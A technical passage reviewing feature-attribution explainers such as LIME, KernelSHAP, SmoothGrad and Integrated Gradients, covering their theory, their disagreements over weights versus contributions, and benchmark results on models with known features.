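| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both of two code words | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
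| Either of two code words | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Any of three code words | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Leave-one-out was perfect when every code word was necessary and much worse when the code words could replace each other. With two interchangeable words, deleting one left the probability of "immediate" at 0.97 or higher, so the ranking depended on tiny fluctuations.

But removing words jointly was not always enough. With three interchangeable words, LIME did slightly worse than leave-one-out, and a random ranking scored 0.41. The kernels probably explain this. One of three interchangeable words matters only in copies without the other two, and LIME weights those copies less than nearly complete ones. KernelSHAP gives a high weight to nearly empty copies, where a single code word has its full effect.

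The advantage of joint removal was smaller on more ordinary inputs. Delaunay tested the smallest model on 100 inputs, some of them artificial triage notes and others sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. On the sentence pairs, comprehensiveness for the main question was 0.59 for leave-one-out, 0.66 for both LIME and KernelSHAP, and 0.20 for random rankings. But LIME's sufficiency was slightly worse than leave-one-out's (0.289 against 0.277).

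Leave-one-out also agreed best with the words human annotators highlighted and with the clinical warning signs planted in the triage notes. This agreement is evidence about plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the model may rely on words a person would not choose.

Some of the apparent redundancy comes from measuring probabilities, which compresses differences near 0 and 1. In Delaunay's example of a triage note with two warning signs, deleting one lowers the log odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Fitting the scores to log odds avoids this compression and needs no extra model calls. KernelSHAP found the interchangeable code words equally well on both scales.

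One score per word cannot show which kind of rule the model follows. The original two-sensor alarm, which either sensor can set off, and the safe that needs both keys have the same Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5). Delaunay therefore also computed scores for pairs of words. For the rule with three interchangeable words, the pair scores identified the complete rule in 57% of cases using probabilities and 89% using log odds.

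The test was practical because these models are fast. An explanation with 512 combinations took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster ones and 4 to 41 minutes on a model that writes out its answers.

### Tabular LIME on linear models

Unlike a word, which can be removed, a number such as a patient's age has no natural "off" state, so LIME's software for tables divides each numerical feature into bins, by default four with equal shares of the training data. To generate an altered copy of the input, the software picks a random bin for each feature independently and draws a value within it. A feature counts as "on" if its new value is in the same bin as the original.

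In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg derive the scores that this procedure approaches as the number of samples grows. For a linear model with weights wⱼ, their formula simplifies to

φⱼ = wⱼ × (mⱼ − m̄ⱼ)

where mⱼ is the mean sampled value in the input's bin and m̄ⱼ is the average of the means of the other bins. Each score is therefore proportional to the model's partial derivative, wⱼ. But the multiplier differs between features, so the ranking can differ from the ranking of the weights. The scores are closer to contributions, and they resemble the SHAP scores of a linear model, wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean).

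Suppose a feature's training values are spread evenly between −10 and 10. The table shows the number that multiplies its weight.

| Value of the feature | LIME, 4 bins | LIME, 5 bins | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.33 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

With five bins, values of −1 and 1 both fall in the central bin, whose mean equals the average of the other four. The score is then zero whatever the feature's weight. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a linear model of ten features, where changing from four bins to five moved every score to nearly zero. They object that changing the bins should not erase a meaningful feature.

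The objection is strongest if the reader takes the scores as weights. If the reader takes them as contributions, a score near zero is reasonable for a value near the average. The result with four bins is harder to defend, because changing the value from 1 to −1 reverses the score's sign and moves the score by 6.67 times the weight, while changing it from 1 to 3 leaves the score unchanged.

The theory also shows that if a model doesn't use a feature, that feature's score approaches zero as the number of samples grows. This holds for any bounded model, because LIME samples the features independently. For additive models, which are sums of functions of single features, each score depends only on that feature's own function. With a finite number of samples, however, unused features receive small random scores rather than exact zeros. The theory describes LIME without feature selection, so sparsity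 still has to come from K-LASSO or a cut-off.

Trees cause more problems for LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a regression tree on a function of two features that is flat apart from one bump. For inputs far from the bump, where the tree's output was flat, LIME still gave a high score to one feature if the input and the bump were in the same bin for that feature. The kernel measures distance only by how many features are in a different bin, so such inputs count as fairly close to the bump. The problem should be less visible with many features, because inputs line up with a bump less often.

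The surrogate also generally fails to match the model at the input, even if the model is linear. It uses only whether each feature is inside or outside the input's bin, so it makes the same prediction for every input in the same set of bins. For f(x) = x with four bins, it predicts 2.5 for every input between 0 and 5. More samples make this prediction more stable but no more accurate. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis of a modified version of LIME, likewise proves that the surrogate's error at the input is generally bounded away from zero. An explanation can therefore name the right features of a linear model even when the surrogate is inaccurate.

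### The kernel width

The default kernel for tabular data is barely local. A copy with k features in different bins from the input's has a weight of exp(−k / 2ν²), and Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as ν = √(0.75d) for d features. A copy that differs in all d bins therefore still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy that shares all the input's bins.

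For linear models, the kernel width makes no difference, because the kernel weights all the other bins of a feature equally and the width drops out of the formula. For non-linear models, it can matter a great deal. In a test on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature whose score changed sign as the width varied.

With a different kernel, the width can remove a feature even from a linear model. The earlier analysis assumes normally distributed samples and weights them by their actual distance from the input. The scores then approach

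φⱼ = −wⱼθⱼ / [αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)]

Here αⱼ is the weighted share of samples in the input's bin, and −θⱼ/αⱼ is the weighted mean of feature j within that bin minus its weighted mean over all samples. The formula is again the feature's weight times the difference between its means inside and outside the bin, but the means now depend on ν.

Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that the model ignores. At ν = 1, the scores were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the rest. The score of x₁ was almost three times as large in magnitude as that of x₂, although their weights are equal in magnitude. At ν = 0.53, the score of x₂ was zero but that of x₁ was not.

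The score vanishes when the centre of the weighted samples coincides with the midpoint c of the input's bin, which happens at

ν² = s²(xⱼ − c) / (c − μ)

if the right-hand side is positive, with μ and s as the mean and standard deviation of the training values. For a feature with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a value of 0.5 in a bin from 0 to 0.67, the critical width is about 0.7. At narrower widths, the score has the wrong sign. A user who sees only one explanation has no way to notice.

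For on/off features, narrowing the kernel brings back the weakness of leave-one-out. If the weight of a copy of the alarm input falls by a factor of ten for each sensor that is off, each smoke sensor scores 0.08 and the heat sensor ranks first with 0.1. As the kernel narrows further, only copies with a single sensor off still affect the fit, and the least-squares scores approach the leave-one-out scores, (0, 0, 0.1).

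LIME's software may never reach this limit, because its penalty on large surrogate weights can push all the scores to zero first. Gaudel et al. attribute the failure to LIME generating its samples without regard to σ and only afterwards weighting them by distance. If switching off one part moves a copy a distance of 1 from the input, the copy's weight is 0.17 for σ = 0.75 but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.1, nearly all the weight is on the input itself, and a constant surrogate fits that single point perfectly.

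An alternative, s-LIME, makes the sampling itself local by drawing copies of the input at a distance that matches σ, and it weights them equally. This requires parts of the input to be able to be partly present, so a superpixel fades towards black instead of disappearing. For tabular data, s-LIME adds normally distributed noise to the input. As σ shrinks, the scores approach the gradient instead of collapsing.

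s-LIME usually improved the fit on smooth models. For a neural network trained on data about reoffending, the average R² rose from 0.31 with LIME to 0.79 with s-LIME. For one image network on handwritten digits, R² did not improve (0.57 with LIME, 0.56 with s-LIME). These comparisons tend to favour s-LIME, because each R² is measured in the explainer's own neighbourhood and a smooth model is easier to fit in a smaller one. However, recall on a logistic regression for the same reoffending data also rose, from 0.52 to 1.00, so the gain was not just an effect of the measure.

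The width σ that gave the highest R² varied between inputs. It was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three time series that the same deep network classified. Gaudel et al. recommend choosing the σ with the highest R² because, in their tests, the explanations recovered known features best where R² peaked.

Because s-LIME approaches the gradient, it shares the gradient's limitations. At a very small σ, it gives every feature of a decision tree a score of zero, so Gaudel et al. advise a larger σ for such models. They also state that s-LIME cannot handle text, because words cannot be partly present.

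### Sampling noise and the selected features

LIME and sampled KernelSHAP can give different attributions when run twice on the same input, because they choose perturbations at random. Garreau and von Luxburg's error bound for LIME shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of perturbed samples, so halving the bound takes four times as many model calls.

Small errors in the scores can produce large changes in a short list of features. Suppose only one place remains on the list for two features with true scores of 0.10 and 0.09, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lower-scoring feature is listed in 36% of runs. Taking four times as many samples reduces this only to 24%, while taking 100 times as many reduces it to about 0.02%. The list doesn't show the reader when the choice was nearly random.

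Delaunay measured how quickly rankings settle by comparing them with the same explainer's ranking from 1,024 combinations. The table shows the average overlap between the top 20% of words in the two rankings, for ten inputs and one type of question.

| Combinations | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 512 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Even with 512 model calls, about a fifth of the top words differed from those in the larger run, which also has sampling noise.

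In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) looked at the selected features directly. They generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide the inputs into six regions, each with a different linear rule that determined the label from three of the features. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one input from each region, and recorded the three features that K-LASSO selected in each run.

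The selection changed from run to run. LIME also tended to choose the features that divided the data into regions instead of those in the local rule. For one input, drawing the samples from a range one-tenth as wide recovered the three features of the local rule. Drawing more samples from the original range would not have corrected the choice of features, because those samples would still have reflected the forest's behaviour over a larger neighbourhood. The blame problem also applies here, because the forest may not have learned the local rules.

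The instability was not universal. Zhang and colleagues found little variation for a random forest trained to imitate a commercial reoffending score. For a text classifier, LIME selected the same three words in every run on one document. Rerunning the explainer and reporting how often it selects each feature would show a user whether the explanation is stable, but it would multiply the number of model calls. It would not reveal a badly chosen neighbourhood, because an explainer can select the same wrong features every time.

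## Why the two families agree or disagree on the same model

LIME fits a linear surrogate to a model's outputs on altered inputs, while SmoothGrad averages the model's derivatives. Han and colleagues proved that both methods, along with six other common explainers, in effect fit a linear approximation to the model near the input. The eight differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in the loss, the measure of mismatch that the fit minimises.

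### One problem, eight versions

For a model f and an input x, the explanation is the linear surrogate g that minimises

E_ξ [ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

Here ξ is random noise that alters the input, E_ξ is the average over this noise, and ℓ is the loss. The noise can add to the feature values or multiply them. Han and colleagues require the average loss to be zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered input.

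For the perturbation-based explainers, the loss is the squared difference between outputs. For the gradient-based ones, Han and colleagues use a gradient-matching loss:

ℓ = ‖∇_ξ f(x_ξ) − ∇_ξ g(x_ξ)‖²

where x_ξ is the altered input and ∇_ξ is the vector of derivatives with respect to the noise. This loss compares slopes instead of outputs, so it determines the surrogate's weights but not its constant term.

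The last column of the table shows the scores for the four-feature linear model, f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0x₄, at the input (0.1, 1, 1, 1).

| Explainer | How the noise alters the input | Loss | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Adds normally distributed noise that shrinks to zero | Gradient matching | (3, −2, 0.1, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | Adds normally distributed noise | Gradient matching | (3, −2, 0.1, 0) |
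| C-LIME | Adds normally distributed noise | Squared error | (3, −2, 0.1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the input by a number that approaches 1 | Gradient matching | (0.3, −2, 0.1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | (0.3, −2, 0.1, 0) |
| LIME | Switches random features off, favouring copies close to the input | Squared error | (0.3, −2, 0.1, 0) |
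| KernelSHAP | Switches random features off, favouring nearly full and nearly empty copies | Squared error | (0.3, −2, 0.1, 0) |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Squared error | (0.3, −2, 0.1, 0) |

Averaging gradients, as SmoothGrad does, is equivalent to fitting a linear surrogate to the model. The surrogate has the same gradient everywhere, its weight vector w, so the loss is the average squared distance between w and the model's gradients at the noisy copies of the input. The mean of those gradients, which is the SmoothGrad score, minimises this loss. For Integrated Gradients, the noise multiplies the features, so the chain rule multiplies each derivative by xᵢ. Averaging over multipliers from 0 to 1 then gives the usual formula with a baseline of zero.

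Some of the eight methods fit the definition only loosely. Occlusion's surrogate has to match the fall in output instead of the output itself. LIME's surrogate takes binary inputs, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that using it to imitate a model with continuous inputs is not true function approximation. Their version of LIME also doesn't limit the number of features, so their result doesn't explain differences in sparsity.

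Other explainers fall outside the framework. Guided backpropagation, which changes the rules for passing derivatives back through a network, can produce scores that don't depend on the model. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network, can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

### Fitting outputs and averaging gradients

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, had already connected one explainer from each family. They defined C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features that omits the kernel, the bins and the limit on the number of features. C-LIME samples points from a normal distribution centred on the input, runs the model on them and fits a linear surrogate by ordinary least squares.

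If the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent for each feature, the C-LIME score of feature i approaches

cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

as the number of copies grows, where a is a noisy copy of the input. This is the standard formula for a regression slope. By Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions, it equals the average of the derivative ∂f/∂aᵢ over the noisy copies, which is what SmoothGrad estimates. *GLIME* (2023) derives the same equivalence.

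For example, the gradient of f(x) = x³ at x = 1 is 3. With σ = 0.5, both C-LIME and SmoothGrad approach 3.75, because the curve is steeper on average across the neighbourhood than at its centre. With σ = 0.1, both approach 3.03. The two explainers agree at any noise level, and both approach the plain gradient as the noise shrinks.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME can still differ when they use few samples, because each copy gives SmoothGrad a derivative for every feature but gives C-LIME only one output. In the four-feature linear model, SmoothGrad needs one copy to find the exact weights, while C-LIME needs five to determine four weights and a constant. Agarwal and colleagues tested small neural networks on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online purchases. The two methods' scores nearly matched from about 100 copies, far fewer than the theory required, though SmoothGrad's converged faster.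 These datasets had at most 15 features. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, C-LIME fitted by ordinary least squares would need more than 150,000 copies.

The noise level σ also affects stability. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the model's gradient never exceeds M in length, moving the input by a distance r changes either explainer's expected scores by at most Mr/(2σ). Halving σ makes the explanation more local but doubles this bound.

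Agarwal and colleagues state the equivalence for any function, but Stein's lemma doesn't apply to functions with jumps. For example, a decision tree with a single split could return 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. At x = 0.5 with σ = 1, C-LIME gives a score of about 0.35, because some copies fall on the other side of the split. SmoothGrad gives 0 at any noise level. The two methods can therefore disagree on trees, because C-LIME uses outputs and SmoothGrad uses derivatives.

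### Weights from some explainers, contributions from others

For the linear model, the scores in the table fall into two groups, each with methods from both families. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each feature's contribution. C-LIME, a perturbation-based explainer, agrees with SmoothGrad and disagrees with LIME, even though it is a version of LIME. The most important feature is x₁ according to C-LIME and x₂ according to LIME.

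Whether the two families agree depends on whether the noise adds to the features or multiplies them. When it multiplies them, the surrogate takes the multipliers ξᵢ as input instead of the altered feature values. A linear model's output is then Σ wᵢxᵢξᵢ, apart from any constant, and the surrogate Σ vᵢξᵢ matches it only if vᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. If the surrogate took the altered values xᵢξᵢ as input, it would match the model with vᵢ = wᵢ.

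Han and colleagues point out that this small change would turn gradient times input into the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients into the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. But it can't recover the weight of a feature whose value is zero, because zero times anything is zero.

### Are contributions a failure?

Han and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between explainers, called model recovery. If the explained model is linear, some noise distribution of the explainer's type should make the surrogate identical to the model. On continuous inputs, the explainers that return weights pass this test and those that return contributions fail. For yes-or-no features, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, because continuous noise makes no sense there. They find none of the eight explainers suitable for other discrete features, such as counts.

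They also give a reason to distrust on/off perturbations, and it doesn't depend on the weights of a linear model. An on/off explainer tests each feature at only two values, so it can miss anything that happens between them. For example, f(x) = sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so an on/off explainer finds no effect at x = 1, although the slope there is −π.

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) take the opposite view of what an attribution should return. They argue that an ideal attribution for a linear model is proportional to the feature's coefficient times its value, and that gradients are unsuitable for measuring a feature's effect on an individual prediction. They also object to benchmarks that use gradients as the correct answer when judging explainers designed to divide the output among features.

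To illustrate this, they trained a neural network on 2,000 simulated examples of

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₄ is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave X₄ a score close to 1 in every case, including those where it was 0 and added nothing. These scores correctly describe what would happen if X₄ increased, but they don't explain how the prediction arose.

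Two explainers that both return contributions can still disagree if their baselines differ. X₂ averages 2 in this simulation, so its average contribution is about 2 relative to zero but about 0 relative to the mean.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that contributions follow from three common requirements:

- The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction.
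- A feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- The attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.

On a linear model, any explainer that meets these requirements must score each feature as its weight times its difference from its baseline. It therefore fails model recovery unless every feature with a non-zero weight is one unit above its baseline. For smooth non-linear models, the score is the gradient times this difference, plus a remainder that depends on the model's curvature. This result is only a qualified defence of contributions, because Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the requirements too restrictive.

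For a linear model, the two families differ mostly in units. Anyone who knows the input and the baseline can recover a feature's weight by dividing its contribution by its difference from the baseline, unless that difference is zero. Failing model recovery is therefore weak evidence that an explainer is unfaithful. The bigger danger is that a reader mistakes a contribution for a weight, or a weight for a contribution.

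For a non-linear model, dividing the contribution by the input's distance from the baseline no longer gives the gradient. Sarpong and Commey use the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. The contribution is 0.993 and the gradient is 0.034. The distance is 1, so the division leaves 0.993, which is the average slope between 0 and 1 rather than the slope at the input.

The two kinds of score can even have opposite signs. Suppose a model predicts the benefit of a drug as 10x − x² for a dose x. At a dose of 7 the benefit is 21, so the dose contributes +21 relative to taking nothing. But the gradient is −4, so a slightly higher dose would reduce the benefit. A doctor deciding whether to raise the dose needs the gradient or the model's prediction for a dose of 8.

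*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this problem for explainers that meet the first and third requirements above, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. On model classes as rich as neural networks, these explainers can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question precisely, after which running the model repeatedly can outperform more complex attribution methods. The theorem is a good reason not to read contributions as predictions about small changes, but they can still be used to measure how a prediction differs from a baseline.

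### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even explainers that return the same kind of score can disagree when a model is non-linear, because a linear surrogate cannot match the model everywhere. Han and colleagues measure this limitation by

d(f, G) = min_g max_x ℓ(f, g, x)

where G is the set of allowed surrogates and ℓ(f, g, x) is the mismatch at a single input x. For each surrogate, one finds its largest error over all possible inputs, and d is the smallest of these largest errors.

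Their theorem states that however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d. The proof takes three steps:

1. Find the input where the explanation's surrogate has its largest error.
2. This error is at least d, because d is the best that any surrogate can achieve.
3. Define a new neighbourhood as the straight line from the explained input to this worst input. The line includes the worst input, so the largest error on it is at least d.

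For example, let f(x) = x² for inputs from 0 to 2. The best linear surrogate over the whole range is 2x − 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5, so d = 0.5 if the loss is the absolute error. The gradient at x = 1 gives the surrogate 2x − 1, which is very accurate near x = 1 but wrong by 1 at both ends of the range.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The bad neighbourhood may include cases far from the input that the reader doesn't care about. In the example, the gradient's surrogate is wrong by at most 0.01 for any input within 0.1 of x = 1. The theorem also concerns only the largest error, so the average error in the bad neighbourhood may be small.

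It also doesn't show that all explainers are equally good. Every explanation of a non-linear model is poor in some neighbourhood, but some explanations, such as one that gives the whole score to a feature the model ignores, are poor in every neighbourhood. Once someone has chosen a neighbourhood and a loss, the best explanation is the surrogate that minimises that loss.

For linear models, d is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. One set of weights is correct in every neighbourhood.

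### Three experiments

Han and colleagues tested their results on two datasets. One has 2,938 records of countries' health, economic and demographic data, which the models use to predict life expectancy. The other has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, which the models use to predict whether the applicant will avoid falling 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, and explained predictions for 100 random test points.

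One experiment ran standard software for seven of the explainers (all except C-LIME) and compared the output with surrogates fitted directly from the definitions in the table. Each explainer's scores were closest to those of its own surrogate. On the networks, as on the linear example, SmoothGrad's scores were similar to the plain gradient's, and the other five explainers' scores were similar to one another.

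Another experiment tested how well the methods recover the regression models. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient matched the weights of the life-expectancy model, while the other five methods matched the weights multiplied by the inputs. The logistic regression gave similar results. These results confirm that the software works as expected from the algebra, but they are not independent evidence about which score is better.

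In the remaining experiment, setting features to zero favoured the explainers that return contributions, while adding random noise favoured SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. Han and colleagues report this reversal on both datasets and for all the models, whether they altered the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked features.

Han and colleagues present this reversal as illustrating the no-free-lunch theorem, but the difference between weights and contributions is enough to produce it. In the four-feature linear model, setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 0.3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 2, so the zeroing test favours explainers that rank x₂ first. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the output by an average of 0.24 for x₁ and 0.16 for x₂, so the noise test favours explainers that rank x₁ first. The theorem can't explain the reversal here because the model is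 linear. Han and colleagues' tests also included linear regression.

The neural networks may also have been close to linear. On the credit data they were 75% accurate, compared with 74% for logistic regression. On the life-expectancy data their squared error was only about 16% lower than that of linear regression. The division into two groups might be less clear on models with stronger non-linear effects.

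Infidelity tests can favour one group in the same way. Sarpong and Commey give the formula for the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity. By Stein's lemma, this formula equals SmoothGrad's expected score when the noise added to the input is normally distributed, so an infidelity test with that noise favours SmoothGrad by construction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* distinguishes tests that define different quantities, such as setting features to zero and adding noise, from tests that estimate the same quantity with different errors.

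### Disagreements on non-linear models

The difference between weights and contributions doesn't explain why explainers that all remove features disagree with one another. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace these disagreements to interactions between features and to statistical dependence among them. Their example is

f(x) = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

where x₁ averages zero, x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is higher. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the product adds 3 to the output. An explainer that measures the effect of x₁ with all other features unknown gives it a score of 0, because positive and negative values of x₂ cancel out. One that removes x₁ while keeping the others gives it 3. Shapley values split the interaction and give it 1.5.

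Dependence between features matters when an explainer fills in missing ones. If the explainer draws x₃ without regard to x₄, x₄ gets credit only for its own term, whereas if it draws values of x₃ that are realistic given x₄, x₄ also gets credit for part of the effect of x₃.

Herbinger and colleagues reduce these disagreements by dividing the inputs into regions. Among inputs with x₂ = 1, the product is 3x₁, and all three ways of scoring x₁ agree. This complements the result of Han and colleagues but doesn't replace it, because the four-feature linear model has no interactions and its weights and contributions still differ, even if its features are independent.

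The two families can also fail in different ways on non-linear models. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests explainers on hand-built neural networks whose behaviour is known. All the explainers did well on the simplest linear models, but LIME and KernelSHAP tended to do worse on strongly non-linear ones. In one set of networks, two conflicting features pushed the gradients of the hidden layers to zero, so gradient-based explainers gave both features a score of zero.

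An explainer that estimates Shapley values by sampling was among the best on these networks, but KernelSHAP performed poorly. This is surprising because both methods estimate the same values. Sampling error or software settings may explain the difference, in which case it would reflect poor estimation rather than a disagreement about what to measure.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for Akhavan Rahnama's warning that success on simple models doesn't establish success on complex ones. In the paper, an explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can change direction right next to the explained point. SHAP scores are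 likewise uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

Explanations become informative under stronger assumptions. Gradients are informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small enough, and SHAP scores are informative for shallow trees. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

This standard is demanding because a gradient gives the exact slope at the input, even if it provides little information about the rest of the function.

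## Recovering known features in logistic regressions, decision trees and additive models

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME identifies the features that simple models are known to use, and later tests have also checked the attribution scores. The results conflict. SHAP does little better than chance in one benchmark and almost perfectly in another, mainly because the two treat different scores as correct.

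### The 2016 recall test

Ribeiro and colleagues used 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 reviews of DVDs, each labelled positive or negative. For each dataset they trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree on 1,600 reviews, using words as features, and kept 400 reviews for testing. Neither model used more than ten features for any review. Four explainers then named up to ten words for each test review:

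- LIME fitted its surrogate to 15,000 altered copies of the review.
- The Parzen-window method fitted a smooth imitation of the classifier and named the ten features with the largest gradients.
- Greedy removal deleted words one at a time until the predicted class changed or it had deleted ten.
- A random baseline drew ten words.

LIME's average recall was above 90% for both models on both datasets, while the Parzen method's was low. Greedy removal did about as well as the Parzen method on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that LIME's explanations are faithful to the models.

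The result is good evidence that LIME can find the words these models use. It is much weaker evidence that LIME is better than gradient-based explainers, because the test used the gradient of an imitation of the logistic regression rather than that of the logistic regression itself. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the imitation did badly because the original classifier had so many dimensions.

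The exact gradient would have found the whole gold set. For a logistic regression, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the weights, so it is zero for every word the model ignores. A review contains at most ten words with non-zero weights, so ranking its words by gradient size puts all of these in the top ten. Recall is therefore 100%, and dropping the words with a gradient of zero makes precision 100% too. This takes one gradient computation instead of 15,000 model calls.

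The ranking must include only words in the review. If the classifier has weights for 200 words and the review contains eight of them, the ten largest gradients may all belong to absent words. Gradient times input avoids this because absent words have an input value of zero, so they score zero.

The comparison with the Parzen method is fairer for decision trees, which have no useful gradient. It is also fair for a user who can run a model but can't see its internals. Such a user can't compute the exact gradient and has to choose between approximating it and using a method like LIME.

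Greedy removal was at a disadvantage for a different reason. It stops once the predicted class changes, even if it has not yet named every word in the gold set. Suppose five words contribute 1.0, 0.8, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.5 to the log odds of a positive review, for a total of 1.2. Deleting the first word leaves 0.2, and deleting the second leaves −0.6, which changes the predicted class. Both deleted words are in the gold set of five, so precision is 1 but recall is 0.4. A reader who wants a short explanation might prefer these two words to all five.

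A decision tree may also classify a review as positive partly because the word "boring" is absent. LIME explains text by deleting words, so it can't attribute a prediction to a word that isn't in the review. Its recall on trees could exceed 90% only if the gold sets contained few absent words. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether LIME can explain predictions that depend on absent words.

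### False positives in a list of ten

Recall does not measure how many irrelevant words an explanation includes, and the test allowed explanations of up to ten words, the largest possible size of a gold set. If a model uses only four words for a typical review, an explainer that always lists ten words and has 90% recall has an average precision of 0.36.

Long lists also make the task easier when reviews are short. Ten random words from a review with 20 different words have an expected recall of 50%.

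Setting K to the size of each gold set would make recall and precision equal, and would remove both the reward for long lists and the penalty for filling them. Delaunay scored explainers this way in the test with planted code words.

Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues measures both precision and recall, but for decisions to trust a prediction rather than for features, so it does not fill this gap. They marked a random 25% of the features as untrustworthy. A prediction deserved trust if it stayed the same when those features were removed from the input, and a simulated user had to judge this from the explanation. For logistic regressions on book reviews, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.6 for LIME, 84.0 for the Parzen method, 53.7 for greedy removal and 14.6 for random lists.

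The simulated user followed different rules for different explainers. With LIME and the Parzen method, the user subtracted the effect of the untrustworthy words and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed, so an irrelevant word with a tiny score did no harm. Because greedy removal and random lists give no scores, the user rejected any prediction whose explanation included an untrustworthy word. Ten random words include at least one untrustworthy word 94% of the time, so the user rejected nearly every prediction with the random baseline. The comparison between LIME and the Parzen method is more useful. The Parzen method's fairly high F1 score suggests that it often found the words with the largest effects, even though its recall was low.

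### Weights or contributions as the correct answer

A test of the scores themselves has to treat either the weights or the contributions as correct, and the choice can make a perfect explainer look flawed. Most of the later tests use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. In the four-feature linear model, the weights are (3, −2, 0.1, 0) and the contributions are (0.3, −2, 0.1, 0). Ranked by absolute size, the two differ only in the order of x₁ and x₂, so an explainer that returns the exact contributions scores 0.8 against the weights. The score can be much lower with more features.

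Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) argue in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* that coefficients are the wrong standard for judging LIME and SHAP. LIME fits its coefficients to rescaled data, and SHAP returns contributions relative to a baseline, so the outputs of both need converting before any comparison.

Akhavan Rahnama's objection that weights are the same for every input, and so describe the model globally, is less convincing. A linear model responds to a one-unit change in a feature in the same way everywhere, so using the weights as the attribution is locally faithful at every input, even though every applicant gets the same explanation.

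Contributions pose their own problem because they depend on a reference value. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* illustrates its gold standard with a logistic regression trained on the logical AND of two inputs. Both weights are 0.422. At the input (1, 0), the contributions relative to zero are 0.422 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the paper treats x₁ as the only contributing feature.

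But the AND of these inputs is 0 because x₂ is 0. If the reference is 0.5, the average of each input over the four possible cases, the contributions are 0.211 for x₁ and −0.211 for x₂. A gold standard with zero as the reference always assigns a contribution of zero to a feature whose value is zero, even when that value decided the outcome.

### OpenXAI and the case for gradients

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) use the coefficients of logistic regressions as the correct answer in *OpenXAI*, a public benchmark for explainers. They explain up to 1,000 test predictions per dataset. The table shows two of their measures on home-equity credit and income data. "Overlap" is the share of the explainer's top K features that are also among the K features with the largest coefficients, averaged over all values of K.

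| Explainer | Credit: rank correlation | Credit: overlap | Income: rank correlation | Income: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
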